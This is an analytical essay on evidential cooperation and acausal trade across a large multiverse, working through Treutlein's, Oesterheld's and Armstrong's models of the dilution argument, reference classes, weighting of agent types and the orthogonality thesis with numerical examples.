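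He thinks that a very high number is probably necessary, since an agent has to imagine all of its partners and could easily get them wrong. Suppose, in this model, that you expect 100 partners over 1,000 types and give accordingly, but there are only 10. You still give up 5 but receive only 1, so you lose 4 instead of gaining the expected 5. You lose whenever you overestimate the number of partners by more than a factor of two. An unbiased expectation already allows for the chance of finding fewer partners than you hoped, but an agent that likes the idea of trade may have a biased one.

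## What changes when the population is very large

A universe big enough for evidential cooperation might contain millions of agents of every type, including your own. The arithmetic so far has left out copies of you, which is reasonable only if you expect few agents of any one type. Treutlein designed his model for large populations, where these copies matter a great deal and provide the main reply to the dilution argument.

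### Treutlein's equation

In the model there are *n* agents, each in its own universe. If your type is *t*, your expected utility is

*EU*(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) *u*(*t′*, *t*)

Here *u*(*t′*, *t*) is the utility that an agent of type *t′* provides to an agent of type *t*. The first term, *u*(*t*, *t*), is what you do for yourself in your own universe, and the rest is what you expect from everyone else. For each type, including your own, you multiply the type's weight by the utility that one of its members would provide to you. The sum of these products is the average value to you of one other agent, and multiplying it by *n* − 1 gives the value of all the others. A sceptic who only averages over possible partners leaves out the *n* − 1.

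Treutlein applies the equation to a prisoner's dilemma with two equally common types. An agent who cooperates gives 2 units of utility to every agent of either type. An agent who defects gives 3 units to every agent of its own type and nothing to the other type. Suppose that either all the agents cooperate or all of them defect.

With only one other agent, defecting is better. Cooperating gives you 2 units from yourself and 2 from the other agent, for a total of 4. Defecting gives you 3 from yourself and an even chance of 3 from the other agent, for an expected total of 4.5. But with ten other agents, cooperating gives you 22 units, while defecting gives you an expected 18.

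When you cooperate, you always give up 1 unit of what you could have done for yourself, and you expect to gain half a unit from each of the other agents. You break even with two others and come out ahead with three or more. With a trillion others, you still give up 1 unit but expect to gain 500 billion, so what you do for yourself hardly matters.

### Your own type has a small weight too

The half unit in this example is a gain minus a loss. When everyone cooperates, each agent of the other type provides you with 2 units instead of nothing, and each agent of your own type provides 2 instead of 3. Each type makes up half of the other agents, so averaged over all of them, you gain 1 unit from the other type and lose half a unit from your own.

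In a large population, most of what you lose by cooperating comes from other agents of your type, who give up the same things you do. The equation multiplies that loss by your type's weight and the gain by the other type's weight. If both weights are tiny, the loss and the gain shrink equally.

Suppose there are a million equally common types, and two of them consider a deal. Each agent would give up 1 unit of value to its own type to provide 3 units to the other.

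| Other agents | You lose | You gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 1 million | 2 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,001 | 3,000,000 |

Your partner's type has a weight of one in a million in every row. If there is only one other agent, the dilution argument is right and the deal is terrible. If there are a trillion, you gain almost three times as much as you lose, about as you would if your type and your partner's were the only two. Step 3 of the dilution argument, that no type has appreciable weight, is true in every row, but in the last row it is no reason to refuse the deal. In a large population, the value of the deal depends on how your partner's weight compares with your own.

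Oesterheld reached a similar conclusion from his simpler calculation, in which agents pick others at random to benefit. He says it suggests that your own preferences have no priority in such a decision over those of the other agents who reason as you do. Based on this idea, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer of ECL on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests benefiting the values of other cooperating agents whenever you can do so more efficiently than you can benefit your own. It also warns that you may be able to use only a small fraction of your total influence over the others.

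A large population doesn't make every trade worthwhile. In Treutlein's prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other type has a weight of 0.3 and your own has 0.7. The other type's cooperation is worth 0.6 units per agent to you, but your own type's cooperation reduces your payoff by 0.7. You lose 0.1 units for each agent in the universe, so a larger population increases your loss. With these payoffs, cooperation benefits you only if the other type's weight is more than a third.

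### Many equally common types

The deal between two types used fixed amounts. If agents can divide their resources as they like, having many types can make trade more valuable.

Treutlein's square-root example from the last section shows how this works. Each agent has one unit of resources, and there are two equally common types. Without trade, the half of the other agents who share your type give you 1 unit each and the rest give you nothing, so you receive an average of 0.5 per agent. With trade, everyone spends half their resources on each type, and you receive √0.5, or about 0.71, from every agent, which is 41% more.

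Treutlein works this out only for two types, but it extends easily to *m* equally common types. Without trade, you receive an average utility of 1/*m* from each agent. With trade, each agent splits its resources equally among the types, and you receive √(1/*m*) from each. Trade therefore multiplies your expected utility by √*m*. With a hundred types, your expected utility per agent rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

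Trade helps because the first resources spent on a goal achieve the most. An agent who spends everything on its own type's goal uses most of its resources where they do relatively little good. If the population stays the same size, more types still leave each agent worse off, with 0.1 instead of the 0.71 it would get with two types, but it would have even less without trade.

In this example, the value of one type of partner depends on how many types are already trading. If only two of the hundred types trade with each other, both gain 41%, as they would if the other ninety-eight didn't exist. If ninety-nine types are already trading and the hundredth joins, the others gain only another 0.5%. The hundredth type adds little because the others already have so many partners, not because it is rarer.

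These figures depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If spending *r* on a type provides *r*^0.9 units instead of √*r*, trade among a hundred types raises your expected utility by only 58%. If returns don't diminish at all, there is no gain from trade, as with Oesterheld's monarchs and their steel. Very small amounts of help may also be useless. With a million types and square-root returns, each agent would spend a millionth of its resources on each type, and everyone would be a thousand times better off than without trade. But if helping a type at all takes a thousandth of an agent's resources, each agent can help only a thousand types. Even if the agents choose those types at random, everyone is about 32 times better off than without trade, provided the population is much larger than the number of types.

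The types don't have to be equally common either. In another of Treutlein's examples, one type makes up three quarters of the population and the other one quarter, and all agents know this. He uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with more weight given to the more common type. Under this deal, every agent spends about 85% of its resources on the more common type and 15% on the rarer one. The more common type gains about 23% and the rarer type about 55%. The rarer type gains proportionally more because it has few members of its own and gets help from many agents of the other type.

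### When agents expect others to be like themselves

Being rare is more harmful when agents of different types have different beliefs about the population. Each agent's existence gives it some evidence that its own type is common. Treutlein thinks it more plausible for agents to consider their own type more likely than others.

In his two-type examples, each type assigns a weight *q* to the other type and 1 − *q* to its own. The table compares the square-root gains from the last section with the gains his formulas give when utility is the logarithm of the resources spent and each agent has a billion units.

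| Weight of the other type (*q*) | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root returns, under the best deal each agent divides its resources in proportion to the squares of the two weights. If the other type has a weight of 0.1 and the agent's own type has 0.9, the ratio is 1 to 81, so each agent spends only about 1.2% of its resources on the other type. This squaring causes the double decrease in the large population. With logarithmic returns, each agent divides its resources in proportion to the weights, so it spends 10% on the other type.

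A weight of 0.01 therefore has very different effects in two of these examples. With a hundred equally common types and square-root returns, every type has a weight of 0.01 and trade makes everyone ten times better off. In the table, a weight of 0.01 leaves a gain of only 0.005%, because your own type has a weight of 0.99 and agents who share your goals already give you nearly everything you could hope for.

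Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with what Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", a situation in which realizing the gains from trade matters much more than getting a larger share of them. An agent with a billion units can give away half and lose only about 3% of the utility it could provide for its own type. If each agent has only 100 units, the gain at equal weights falls from 93% to about 70%.

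Trade stops in the logarithmic case if *q* is too small. An agent with *r* units of resources would spend *qr* units on the other type, and the first unit provides no utility because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Trade therefore requires *q* to be at least 1/*r*, which is one in a billion in the table. The condition printed in the paper has *p* (the weight of an agent's own type) in place of 1 − *p* and the inequality reversed. This appears to be a slip, since the paper's formulas imply the condition given here.

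The dilution argument can still hold if there are many types and each agent believes its own is common. Suppose agents of every type assign their own type a weight of 0.5 and divide the other half equally among a hundred other types. This could happen if everyone expects one type to dominate the universe but has no evidence about which one except their own existence. If we extend Treutlein's square-root formula to this case, the gain from trade is only 0.5%, compared with 41% if the other half went to a single type. In this case, dividing the weight among more types makes trade as a whole less valuable, however large the population is.

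With logarithmic returns and a billion units each, though, the gain falls only from 93% to 71%. Each of the hundred types still receives five million units from every agent, which provides about three quarters of the utility that a billion would. To rely on this version of the argument, a sceptic has to show both that agents should expect to be typical and that small amounts of help achieve little.

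### As many types as agents

The reply to dilution assumes there are many agents of each type. Treutlein raises a doubt about the case where there are as many types as agents, each type with its own values. The term (*n* − 1)*p*(*t′* | *t*) in his equation may then stay roughly constant as the population grows, so you could no longer ignore what you do for yourself.

The square-root example lets us work out what happens between the two extremes. Suppose again that there are *m* equally common types, and write λ for (*n* − 1)/*m*, the number of other agents you expect of each type. The best symmetric deal multiplies expected utility by

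√(1 + (*m* − 1)λ²/(1 + λ)²)

This formula extends Treutlein's model and is not a result from his paper. It agrees with his example of three agents and two types, where λ is 1 and the gain is about 12%. When λ is very large, it gives √*m*, as before. The next table applies it to a population with a thousand other agents.

| Types (*m*) | Other agents expected per type (λ) | Trade multiplies utility by |
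|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.41 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.005 |

The proportional gain from trade is largest when there are about as many types as agents, which is the case that worried Treutlein. You then expect only one other agent of your own type, so you have little without trade, but if everyone cooperates, a thousand agents each give you a little. Treutlein is right that you can't ignore what you do for yourself in this case, since it is half of what you would have without trade. But trade is still valuable in this example.

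The gain becomes small only when the number of types is much larger than the square of the number of agents. With a thousand other agents and a million types, the gain is still 41%. Armstrong's cost formula gave a similar threshold in the last section.

However, the thousand-agent example is much more fragile than the one with a trillion agents. With a million types, each agent spends about half of its resources on others, or half a millionth on each type. If helping a type takes at least a thousandth of an agent's resources, each agent can help only a few hundred types, and you will probably receive nothing, so trade is a bad idea. Trade was still worthwhile under the same restriction when there were far more agents than types, because some of the agents would choose to help you.

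The dilution argument is therefore much stronger if the number of types grows at least as fast as the population. If there are finitely many types and each keeps a fixed share of the population, a large enough universe will contain as many agents of each type as you like. But Treutlein points out that the universe is most likely to be large enough for ECL if it is infinite, and that there may then be a continuum of values with no definite number of types. His model has a finite number of agents and types. He thinks grouping similar values together might give roughly the same results, but that the general case could also raise new problems.

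### What the calculations assume

Like the arithmetic in the last section, all of these results assume that utility is *additive*, so that favours from different universes add up. This rules out goals that concern an average, and Treutlein also excludes values with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse. In the square-root example, the gains from trade depend on diminishing returns applying separately in each universe. Suppose instead that your utility is the square root of the *total* resources that agents everywhere spend on your goals. With a hundred equally common types, your goals receive one hundredth of all resources with or without trade. Trade only spreads that share across more universes, so you gain nothing. Such agents would need some other reason to trade, such as being better placed to achieve each other's goals than their own.

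The calculations also assume that everyone settles on the same bargain. Treutlein analyzes this using a *dependency equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best for it given what its own choice suggests about the others. He shows that any deal that leaves every type at least as well off as it would be without trade can be such an equilibrium. Rational agents could therefore follow many different deals, and they can't use this concept to work out which one to expect. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution is simple and well supported enough for agents in different universes to arrive at it independently.

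In the example where one type makes up three quarters of the population, both types gain from any deal that has everyone spend between about 6% and 44% of their resources on the rarer type. If each type acts on whichever end of that range favours it, the more common type still gains about 22% and the rarer one about 41%. This is close to the 23% and 55% they would get by agreeing, so a disagreement over terms needn't ruin the trade. Disagreement could do more damage where returns are constant. Treutlein gives an example of this in which two agents choose different versions of a fair deal and one ends up worse off than with no deal.

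With two equally common types and square-root returns, if your type shares its resources equally and the other type keeps everything, you lose 29% compared with both types keeping their own resources. If the other type would never cooperate unless yours did, you would need to be at least 41% confident that it will cooperate if yours does for cooperation to be worthwhile.

To work out whether a deal is good for agents of another type, you also need to know what they believe about the population. Treutlein assumes a *common prior*, which means that all agents start with the same probabilities for the types and update them only when they learn their own type. You can then calculate what an agent of any other type would believe. Civilisations that have never met have no obvious reason to share a prior, and Treutlein calls the assumption unrealistic, at least for humans. He says that dropping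 it could reduce the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis".

These examples mostly treat the agents' choices as perfectly correlated. Oesterheld expects very few correlations to be perfect and many more to be weak, but he thinks many weak correlations have much the same implications as a few strong ones. If your choice raises each of a trillion agents' chance of cooperating by one in a million, you can expect a million more of them to cooperate.

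Some correlations might be negative, so that your cooperation makes it more likely that other agents defect. Oesterheld argues that a large population limits how much this can matter. If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of any one agent's choice is at most 1/4. The variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, so the average agent's covariances with all the others must add up to at least −1/4, however many others there are. If the covariances are positive, they can add up to as much as (*n* − 1)/4 in a population of *n* agents, which is 250 billion with a trillion other agents. He suggests that you might therefore act as if positive correlations dominate, because your choice would make little difference otherwise. He adds that this depends on how likely you think the different patterns of correlation are.

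This argument is about the population as a whole, but trade depends on your correlation with agents who have *different* goals. In Treutlein's prisoner's dilemma, suppose all the agents of your own type choose exactly as you do. Their cooperation lowers your payoff by half a unit per agent in the population, while the other type's cooperation raises it by 1 unit. With a very large population, you should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability that agents of the other type cooperate by more than one half.

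## Which agents belong in the class, and how much each one weighs

Whether dilution makes trade worthless depends on how many partners and types of partner there are, and both numbers depend on whom you count. Sceptics who say that possible partners outnumber the atoms in the universe are counting every agent that could exist. Far fewer may actually exist, and even fewer may make choices related to yours.

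### Agents that could exist and agents that might

The widest class contains every logically possible agent, whether or not it exists. An updateless agent has a reason to consider all of them, because she chooses as if she didn't yet know which ones exist. Imaginary partners are also convenient, because you can pick one and reason about it directly instead of estimating how common the various kinds of distant agent are, which is hard.

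*Counterfactual trade*, a LessWrong post, is about deals of this kind. One commenter points out that a partner that really exists in another universe isn't counterfactual, so trade with it is ordinary acausal trade. The commenter can see how two AIs might make a deal as counterfactual agents, by simulating each other and checking that both had modified themselves to keep it, but doubts that a human could do the same.

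The case for a narrower class is that an agent who doesn't exist can't do anything for you. In the wiki article *Acausal trade*, Fox requires each side to infer some probability that a willing partner exists. A superintelligence might conclude, without being told, that other superintelligences exist, because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

This boundary excludes only agents that you know don't exist. An agent with a tiny chance of existing stays in the class with a tiny weight. If the universe is infinite and everything physically possible happens somewhere, the boundary excludes very few agents, so which agents matter depends almost entirely on the weights.

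### Deals made before existence

Armstrong's series *Acausal trade* rules out deals that agents would have made before any of them existed. An extension of his formula shows that accepting such deals would remove almost all dilution.

Suppose there are a million possible utility functions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of having an agent, so the expected number of agents is one. Under a deal made before any agent exists, each agent that comes to exist raises every other function by 1 unit and lowers its own by half a unit for each one it raises. Each function's expected gain from other functions' agents is then about 1 unit. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 500,000 units through its own agent, an expected loss of 0.5. The net gain is 0.5, and it would be the same with a billion functions and a one-in-a-billion chance for each. For agents that already exist, the N²/(2K)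 formula gives a gain of only 0.0000005 with a million types.

But an agent that does exist must give up half a million units for an expected return of one. Armstrong's post on these deals, in *Acausal trade*, is titled "selling non-existence insurance too late". The agent is like a homeowner asked to pay for last year's fire insurance when there was no fire.

An updateless agent might answer that she also pays up in the coin-toss problem, after the coin has landed against her. But she existed before the toss and could have wanted to commit herself, whereas nobody can want a deal before existing. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, mentions Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing who they will be in it. He thinks it unclear whether such a veil can extend to not knowing that you exist.

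### Trading through a middleman

Even if you trade only with agents that might exist, you could end up serving agents that you know don't exist. The argument for this uses a version of the coin-toss problem in which a predictor looks up the millionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $1. If it is even, the predictor gives you $1,000, provided it thinks you would have paid if the digit had been odd.

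We can treat two versions of you as separate agents: Odd, who has a proof that the digit is odd, and Even, who has a proof that it is even. The digit is in fact odd, so Even doesn't exist, and the predictor doesn't simulate it either. Even would very much like Odd to pay the dollar, but Odd knows that Even doesn't exist and has little to offer in return.

A third agent, Carol, hasn't worked out the digit. She thinks Odd and Even each have a 50% chance of existing, and both know she exists. She can agree to represent Even in exchange for some benefit, then offer Odd something in return for paying the dollar. Carol might be your earlier self, before you worked out the digit. In that case the negotiations may be easier, because all three have the same goals.

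The deal looks excellent to Carol, since a $1 payment by Odd could bring Even $1,000. But Even will never pay her, so she would not make the deal if she knew the digit. Even's influence also weakens at each step. If you gave Carol a weight of one in a thousand and she gave Even the same, you would give Even's wishes a weight of about one in a million. Middlemen can therefore bring more goals into a trade, but the only agents they add who can help you are themselves.

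### Agents whose choices are linked to yours

Perhaps most existing agents choose without regard to your choice. Causal decision theorists are the clearest case. Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to cooperate with one who is causally disconnected from you, because that agent would not cooperate in return.

He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and calls it *self-confirming* if it comes true when both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because two agents who believe it will both defect. Under his *anthropic decision theory*, an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same.

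Agents don't have to be identical to belong in the class. Suppose a coin toss determines whether there is one agent (heads) or two (tails), and each can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. The agents support the same cause and give it whatever they win. If they know that they will decide alike, they should pay up to about 67p, because tails brings two winning coupons and heads brings one losing coupon. Now suppose each agent has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. They can still rely on deciding alike at any price below 67p or above 72p. Between those prices neither buys, but they can't rely on deciding alike. If they did, an agent who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would not, so the belief could be false. You can therefore be linked to an agent in one decision and not in another, which makes the class wider than your near-copies.

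An agent counts for less when its choices are less closely linked to one's own. Oesterheld calculates that if two agents make the same choice only 80% of the time, giving up a reward to help the other is worthwhile only when the other's reward is more than five thirds as large as the one given up.

Oesterheld leaves open whether the same holds in more complicated networks, and whether agents would form clusters with those they correlate with most. If agents with the same goals were also the most strongly correlated, clusters would reduce the gains from trade, since such agents have the least to offer one another.

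Some agents might also reason as you do and then do the opposite. Oesterheld expects few of them, because such reasoning makes little evolutionary sense. Suppose you think that one in a thousand agents who have considered whether to cooperate do so, and you learn that a randomly chosen one cooperates. You would probably raise your estimate a little. If that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, you would have to lower it.

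### Helping agents who cannot repay you

Oesterheld argues that when cooperation rests on correlation, it is a mistake to narrow the class further, to agents who can do something for you. Fox narrows it this way in *Acausal trade*, where he requires the weaker side to have something worthwhile to offer the stronger. That requirement makes sense when two agents predict each other, because each acts only in return for what the other does.

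In one thought experiment, a long line of players all reason alike, and each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. The player you help can never repay you, but you don't know your place in the line, so there is probably someone before you facing the same choice. If you give, that player probably gives too, and you can expect about $5. If everyone helped only those who could repay them, everyone would get $2.

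Players may stop giving if they know their places in line. The first player has nobody before her, so she keeps her $2. The second player foresees this and keeps his, and each later player reasons the same way. Updateless players avoid this problem because they would have committed to giving before they learned their places.

Oesterheld gives a similar example set in a multiverse. Luca cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. He also thinks that some universes consist only of computation, and that their inhabitants reason about cooperation much as people do. Nothing they do in their universes matters to him, but he can help them in his own with little sacrifice. Oesterheld thinks he should, because this makes it more likely that other agents will help him, including some he can't help. If Luca looked for a self-serving rule to exclude partners,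 he would have to expect other agents to exclude him in the same way.

The agents you should help and the agents who may help you are therefore different groups. Your gain depends on how many agents may help you, and what you give up depends on how many you help.

To belong in the class, an agent must be able to benefit from what others do. Oesterheld requires it to care about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or states of mind. It must also care about the regions where other cooperators live. Those cooperators must be able to work out its values and have some power to serve them, and everyone must be better off as a result. An agent can meet these conditions without having heard of your part of the universe, but it must care what happens there.

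Oesterheld argues that most people care about consequences to some extent, so the first condition may exclude fewer people than their stated ethics suggest. In a survey of philosophers he cites, only 23.6% described their ethics as consequentialist and 44.1% chose duty-based or virtue ethics, but 68.2% would redirect a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five.

### Cooperators and everyone else

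The only agents Oesterheld recommends excluding for their behavior are those who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Helping them doesn't make it more likely that anyone helps you. The exclusion is also safe, since every cooperator knows it won't apply to her.

How much this matters depends on the form that help takes. In Oesterheld's calculation from an earlier section, you could keep 3 units or give 2 units to each of two agents picked at random, and giving was better because you could expect 4 in return. He assumes that the agents pick only cooperators. If they picked from the whole population and half of it cooperated, you could expect only 2 units and should keep the 3. Promoting a goal that cooperators and non-cooperators share avoids this waste, because the cooperators who have that goal benefit just as much.

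Treutlein models this second kind of help. He divides each type into cooperators, labelled C, and everyone else, labelled D. Within a type, C and D agents have the same goals, but the D agents choose independently of what the C agents do. Any help the D agents give you doesn't depend on whether you cooperate, so it doesn't affect your decision. To decide whether cooperating is worthwhile, you multiply each type's weight by the probability that one of its members is a cooperator.

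Treutlein gives no figures for this, but we can apply it to his prisoner's dilemma with two equally common types. If everyone cooperates, you gain 1 unit per agent from the other type and lose half a unit per agent from your own. If only 1% of each type are cooperators, the gain falls to 0.01 and the loss to 0.005. You still give up 1 unit yourself, so you lose by cooperating when there are ten other agents, but gain about 5 billion units when there are a trillion. In a large enough population, cooperating is therefore still worthwhile even if 99% of agents are non-cooperators.

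Whether cooperation is worthwhile can change if cooperators are more common in some types than in others. Suppose 90% of your own type cooperate and only 30% of the other type do. Your gain from the other type falls to 0.3 units per agent and your loss from your own type to 0.45, so you lose by cooperating, however large the population is. With these payoffs, you gain only if the proportion of cooperators in the other type is more than half that in yours. Agents may well think that those with the same goals are also more likely to make decisions the same way.

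Treutlein doesn't think it is entirely realistic to treat the D agents as independent. For example, you might believe that they are more likely to act uncooperatively if you cooperate.

In a small population, it matters whether an exclusion removes some agents of every type or all agents of some types. By the N²/(2K) formula, removing half the agents of every type cuts the total gain to a quarter, because the remaining agents still have to help just as many types. Removing every agent of half the types only halves the gain.

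### Why the weights cannot all be equal

Even a narrow class may contain infinitely many types. If each type can be described in a finite number of words, we can put them all in a list. The weights on that list have to add up to 1, so they can't all be equal, because equal weights on an infinite list add up to either zero or infinity. It also follows that some finite set of types must hold at least 99% of the weight, and some finite set, possibly larger, must hold at least 99.99%.

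This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the finite set could contain 10¹⁰⁰ types of equal weight. It also doesn't apply to a continuum of values, where we can spread the weight so that every single value has zero weight.

A common way to assign unequal weights is to favour goals that are simple to describe. Suppose each goal's weight is proportional to 2 to the power of −*L*, where *L* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal with a description 10 bits shorter than another's gets 1,024 times the weight. A 20-bit goal would get about 10¹⁰⁷ times the weight of a 375-bit one.

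A description-length prior makes it less plausible that every possible goal is equally negligible, but you can't tell from it which agents exist. The lengths depend on the description language. If translating from one language to another takes 100 bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. In addition, minds come from evolution or design, and neither has to favour the goals that are shortest to write down.

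### The effective number of types

When weights are unequal, the effective number of types, 1/Σ*wᵢ*², is a better measure of how thinly the weight is spread than the number of types. Here *wᵢ* is the weight of type *i*, and Σ*wᵢ*² is the chance that two agents picked independently at random are of the same type. With *K* equally common types, that chance is 1/*K*, so the effective number is the number of equally common types that would give the same chance.

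| Weights | Number of types | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% on one type, the rest spread over a million | 1,000,001 | about 9,900 |
| Half on one type, half spread over a million | 1,000,001 | about 4 |
| ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on without end | infinite | 3 |

In the third row, the common type contributes 0.25 to the sum and the million others together contribute 0.00000025. The sum is almost exactly 0.25, so the effective number is about four.

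The effective number also replaces *K* in the N²/(2K) formula if agents help each type in proportion to its weight and we average the gain over all agents. With one expected partner, the average gain in the third row is 0.125 units, compared with 0.0000005 if all the types were equally common. But this average is misleading, because an agent of a rare type would give up 0.125 units for the common type and expect almost nothing back, so it would refuse. Some of what the common type receives also comes from its own members, who would help it anyway. If no type can end up worse off, an agent of the common type can gain at most about 0.002 units.

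The same weights are much better for trade in a very large population. Suppose everyone agrees on the weights, returns follow Treutlein's square-root rule and all agents divide their resources in proportion to the weights. The common type then gains 41%, whether the other half of the population has one goal or a million, and each rare type does about 1,400 times better than without trade. But a rare type gets only half a millionth of each agent's resources, so it still needs such small amounts of help to be worth something.

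### Splitting a type

A sceptic could seem to create dilution just by dividing the same agents into more types. Splitting one of two equally common types into two identical halves raises the effective number of types from 2 to about 2.7, even though no agent wants anything new.

The agents' bargain doesn't have to change. Treutlein takes his weights for the Nash bargaining solution from Harsanyi and Selten, who set each type's weight equal to its prior probability. In this example, the solution originally maximises *A*^½ × *B*^½, where *A* and *B* are the two types' gains. After the split, it maximises *A*^¼ × *A*^¼ × *B*^½, which is the same quantity. One of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms is that splitting a type into two with identical options and utilities never affects the outcome. They proved their result for two players, and Treutlein believes it should carry over to his larger model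 but hasn't shown this.

If every type on the list had an equal say instead, splitting a type would help it. With square-root returns, everyone would spend about 58% of their resources on that type's goal instead of 50%. Agents would have a reason to argue about how to draw up the list.

Dividing agents into finer types therefore can't create dilution by itself. It does so only if the new types want different things that agents have to provide separately, or have different beliefs about who else exists. Many divisions create types whose goals largely overlap. Suppose help for one of a thousand equally common types is worth 90% as much to each of the others. If we count this overlap as partial identity, the effective number of types is about 1.1 instead of 1,000.

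Anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you can infer from your own existence, has a similar problem. Armstrong compares two popular rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class among the observers who actually exist, so your probabilities can depend on whom you include in it. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all possible observers, and any reference class that covers every situation you could be in gives the same answer.

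He finds a close parallel in what agents value. In the coupon example, an agent who cares about average welfare will pay up to 50p if she counts only the coupon-holders. As she includes more bystanders, her limit rises towards 67p. An agent who cares about total welfare will pay up to 67p however many bystanders she counts. Treutlein's model assumes additive goals, like the second agent's, so adding bystanders to the class doesn't change whether a trade is worthwhile.

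### Unusual agents

Under any set of weights, some agents will seem very unlikely to others and, as Armstrong noted, will have no way to correct that estimate. Such an agent's own existence is evidence that its type is more common than others think, but only agents of that type have this evidence. Suppose everyone starts out 99% sure that a type makes up one in 10²⁰ of the population, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it makes up one in a million. Other agents will give it a weight of about one in a hundred million. A member of the type, once it takes its own existence into account, will be almost certain that the true figure is one in a million. It will then expect a hundred times as many agents like itself as others do, but it has the least reason to trade with those agents.

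An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a large number of people with the same goals, one of whom will decide how humanity uses its resources. You happen to be chosen, and your way of making decisions is unconnected to everyone else's. Distant agents can't know this, so they will treat humanity the same way whatever you do, and it may be rational for you to keep all the resources. If your goals also differ from other people's, you have even less to gain by cooperating.

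Humanity can't exploit this loophole by planning to choose someone like you, because your being chosen would then no longer be so unlikely, and distant agents could take it into account.

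## The orthogonality thesis and opposed desires

The LessWrong commenter who thinks multiverse trades don't work draws two conclusions from the orthogonality thesis, and both need assumptions that go well beyond it. The commenter reasons that if almost any goal is possible, agents' goals must be so scattered that no partner matters, and their desires must almost cancel out.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be a superb planner and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

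Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is good and then want it. If Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, knowing what is good would not be enough. Even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. And if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, an agent could still be brilliant at planning without being fully rational. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will come on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan well.

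Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that it is false taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. Setting such cases aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any goal. Anyone who denies this must say that there is some goal that no efficient agent could ever pursue. That would mean that a human society with huge resources, every incentive and a million years would fail to design such an agent, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe.

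A stronger version appears in Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens paid you a fortune for every paperclip, you would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could reason the same way, so it needn't be any less efficient than you. The article also argues that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that none of them has some property could be false in that many ways.

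A sceptic in a discussion on Arbital compares the argument from numbers to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. The sceptic says the space of minds is "vast, but not arbitrary", and there may be theorems linking great intelligence to certain goals. This is a good reply to the argument from numbers, because that argument would work equally well for any property of a mind. It is less effective against the paperclip argument, which describes how the agent would reason.

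### Possible goals and common goals

All of these arguments are about which agents are possible. Arbital's version of the claim is that for each goal "there exists at least one possible agent" that pursues it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving an intelligent agent some particular goal might still be very hard in practice.

Dilution also requires goals to be spread widely and fairly evenly among the agents that exist, and the orthogonality thesis can be true whether or not they are. Suppose that a million goals are possible. If agents are spread evenly over all of them, the effective number of types is a million. If nine tenths of agents are divided equally among just ten of those goals, the effective number is about 12.

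The commenter is therefore wrong that even a very weak form of the thesis is enough to make your class's contribution negligible. A weak form implies that certain agents could exist, but not how many there are.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames this sort of mistake on the name, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In an informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, though some may only have meant that neither logically implies the other. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that it is easy to make.

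None of this shows that goals *do* cluster. For that we need to know where agents' goals come from.

### What could make goals cluster

Evolution is the most obvious reason some motives might be common. Bostrom would not be surprised if an alien cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Oesterheld thinks that almost everyone in the multiverse either evolved or descends from something that did, so these motives could be very common.

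But two agents can have the same kind of motive and still want different things. An alien that wants to protect its own children doesn't care about yours, and you can't do anything for its children from here. Trade depends on what evolved agents want to happen far away, which Oesterheld calls their far values.

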